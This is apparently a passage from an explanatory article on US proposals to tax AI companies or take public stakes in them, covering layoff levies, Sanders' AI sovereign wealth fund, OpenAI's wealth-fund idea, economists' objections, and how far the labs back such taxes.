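It is hard to decide which layoffs count. Wamhoff and colleagues think a call centre that swaps its staff for chatbots would be a fairly clear case. A law firm that hires fewer graduates would be much harder to tax, because it has dismissed nobody. Employers could also replace staff with contractors, or lose customers to a new company that never hired people. A business that expects to pay $10,000 when it lets someone go may also hesitate to hire.

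States already generally charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former staff claim more benefits. Raising those charges would bring in money without requiring proof that AI ended a job, but a struggling local newspaper would pay on the same basis as a booming bank.

### The Sanders plan

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make each company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales issue enough new shares to give the government 50% of its equity. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, an investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public budgets.

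Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because they would be left with half of the company and lose about half the value of their shares. The shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would also fall in value, from $70 billion to about $35 billion.

Sanders values the public's shares at $7 trillion, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of that each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI together at about $7.7 trillion. Half of that is less than $4 trillion, so Sanders' estimate must also include chip makers and data centre owners.

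The fund probably couldn't pay this much in cash. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Alphabet and Meta paid about $15 billion in dividends in 2025, and half of that is about $22 per American. Other companies would add something, and the public could use its votes to demand higher dividends. But a lab that paid them would have less to spend on computing.

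A $1,000 payment would replace 2% of the bookkeeper's old salary. If the fund did produce $350 billion a year, that money could instead provide $30,000 each to more than 11 million displaced workers. Sanders argues that everyone should be paid because AI companies built their models from everyone's books, code and conversations.

His plan also aims to give the public some control over the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could try to block products that threatened jobs. Congress has never used a tax to take part-ownership of companies, and shareholders would almost certainly challenge the plan in court.

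| | What it taxes | Who probably pays | How to avoid it | What it might raise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy on AI use | Token value or AI revenue | Mostly customers | Run an open-weight model in-house | $2 billion a year from Anthropic at 3% |
| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a normal return | Shareholders | Move profits abroad or spend them | $23 billion from Alphabet and Meta at the invented rate; nothing from Anthropic now |
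| Higher capital gains tax | Gains on shares, usually when sold | Founders and investors | Keep the shares or donate them | Up to $4.8 billion, once, from Anthropic's founders |
| Layoff levy | Jobs that employers cut | Employers, and people they decide not to hire | Use contractors or stop hiring | $10 billion for a million jobs at $10,000 each |
| Public shareholding | Half of each large AI company | Existing shareholders | Move the company abroad | $350 billion a year by Sanders's estimate, if dividends are high enough |

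### Why AI shares are not like oil

Sanders compares his fund to those of Alaska and Norway. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a fund, which invests them in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state can spend the earnings but not the principal. Residents get a cheque each year. It fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, partly because politicians also use the earnings to run the state.

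Norway taxes oil companies heavily, owns part of the oilfields, and saves the proceeds in a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year. That money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians get it as public services and lower taxes instead of cheques.

In both places the government had a strong claim to the oil before it set up a fund, and nobody could move an oilfield to another country. AI companies belong to their shareholders, and a lab can move much more easily. Oil also brought in cash that the funds could spread over thousands of investments. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares and would have to keep them, so a crash in one industry could wipe out most of its value.

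The amounts per person also differ. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, which is roughly $120,000 for each resident. The $7 trillion fund would hold about $21,000 for each American.

### OpenAI's proposal and the talks with Trump

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, AI companies would provide the initial money, the fund would buy long-term investments, and citizens would receive dividends. The proposal doesn't specify how much each company would contribute or whether contributions would be mandatory. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and promises research grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI's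 *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants in August, which would total $1.4 million in cash if each were for the maximum amount. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger economic programme may also study windfall taxes and funds like Norway's.

Altman met Sanders in the spring to discuss public ownership. They agree that citizens should have a stake, but Mollenkamp quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, which goes further than Altman has proposed.

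On 10 June President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back". Huamani quotes him as predicting that "the public will become very rich". Altman had suggested giving the public 5% of OpenAI and wanted other AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that quotes the Financial Times. The Fulcrum values 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, and 5% of all the leading AI companies, including Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, at around $800 billion. If the government sold the whole $800 billion stake at once, it would raise about $2,350 per American. If it instead spent 5% of the stake's value each year, it could support 1.3 million displaced workers, which would help each of them far more than a single payment of $2,350.

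*What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an LPE Project article by supporters of compulsory public ownership, reports that Trump and Altman then indicated that any such stake would be voluntary. It calls the voluntary version a form of corruption in which companies buy lighter regulation. It has no proof of such a bargain, but a president who negotiates gifts from companies he also regulates invites the suspicion. The talks don't appear to have produced an agreement by December. Anthropic did set aside 5% of its shares in October, but for a fund that its own board controls.

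### The economists' objections

Many economists who want to tax the gains from AI still oppose a tax on AI itself. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, argues that automation lowers prices, so people spend more and the resulting growth creates jobs, and that a tax would slow this process. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar replies that slowing job losses is one of the tax's aims. Both sides probably exaggerate the effect of a 3% levy, because it adds only $150 to the cost of replacing the bookkeeper. A tax high enough to slow automation noticeably would also make AI more expensive for a hospital that uses it to find tumours.

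The objection to taxing inputs is that businesses use AI to make other things, and a tax on one input pushes them towards a less efficient mix. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that governments should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and then tax the results. He adds that if a tax lowers investors' returns, they will put their money elsewhere, leaving workers with fewer tools and lower wages.

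Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, offer a partial answer by separating AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce things. Congress could tax a chatbot subscription used for planning holidays while exempting a model that designs drugs. This protects production, but it would also exempt a model that replaces a bookkeeper. Another reply is that labour is also an input, and governments already tax it heavily, so a modest tax on automation might make the choice between hiring a person and using a model more neutral. Ending the early deduction for machines would do so more directly.

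How easily a lab could avoid a tax by moving abroad depends on what the government taxes. The Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, two think tanks that generally favour lower taxes, warn that burdens on American data centres would send them overseas. A levy on sales to American customers is harder to escape, because a lab would owe it wherever its computers were, and leaving the American market would mean losing those customers. A tax that takes half of a company is a much stronger reason to leave, and Sanders's bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid it. Those rules would do less to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

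Public ownership also gives the state a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. If a new safety rule cut AI share prices by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100, and people would complain to politicians. Norway limits the problem by investing only abroad and taking small stakes. Sanders instead gives the commission goals such as worker welfare and public safety, and protects its directors from lawsuits when they put those goals ahead of profit. That could work if the commission took the goals seriously, but the president would choose its members.

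Non-voting shares would avoid political control, but the government would still want their price to rise. It would also need another way to make AI companies pay for disruption to the labour market, because owning their shares wouldn't necessarily do so (Fortune, 2026).

### Endorsing a tax and lobbying for one

Amodei has gone further than most chief executives by naming taxes that he and his company would pay. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he argued for a progressive tax that could target AI profits, and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments could pay for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

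He made this conditional on AI first causing large job losses and permanently reducing the demand for workers. Nobody could confirm for years that the drop in demand was permanent. A government can borrow to support people in the meantime, as it does in recessions, but Casar would start collecting while unemployment was still low. That seems safer, because setting up a tax and filling a trust fund both take time.

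Supporting a tax in an essay requires little of a lab, while lobbying for one means backing a particular bill with a specific rate and spending money and political goodwill to get it passed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes or public ownership. Amodei says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its policy proposals, but its framework lists levies on tokens, computing or revenue only as possibilities, and the bill it circulated in Congress in the autumn was about safety.

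US companies have to report every quarter which issues and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. A filing that listed Casar's bill would not, on its own, show whether a lab had lobbied for or against it.

The bills differ a great deal in what they would do for the bookkeeper.

| | What she could get | Progress in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casar's token and revenue tax | A chance at a publicly funded job in a field such as childcare or housing | Introduced in August; referred to two committees |
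| Kelly's three taxes | At least 75% of her wage for 26 weeks, or $18,750 | Introduced in September; no co-sponsors at first |
| Sanders's share fund | About $1,000 a year, if Congress chose cash payments | Introduced in June; no co-sponsors by late September |
| Wyden's data centre tax and benefits bill | Better unemployment benefits, and income support while she retrains | Drafts published in October |

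Kelly's proposal would do the most for her in the first six months. His fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, so it could pay out before the taxes came in, though it would have to repay the money. Wyden's proposals probably have the most political support. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, as a co-sponsor of the benefits bill. That bill would also create an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers.

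None of these proposals has become law, and any bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats can reintroduce them once they control both chambers, but Trump could veto them. Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* quotes a tax specialist at the accounting firm PwC who was "not hearing anything" from Republicans about taxing AI.

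A lab that wanted such a tax could say publicly what rate it would accept. According to Osmonbekov, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has publicly said his company was willing to pay 10% on its use of AI tokens. A 10% tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise $6.8 billion a year, enough to support about 227,000 displaced workers.
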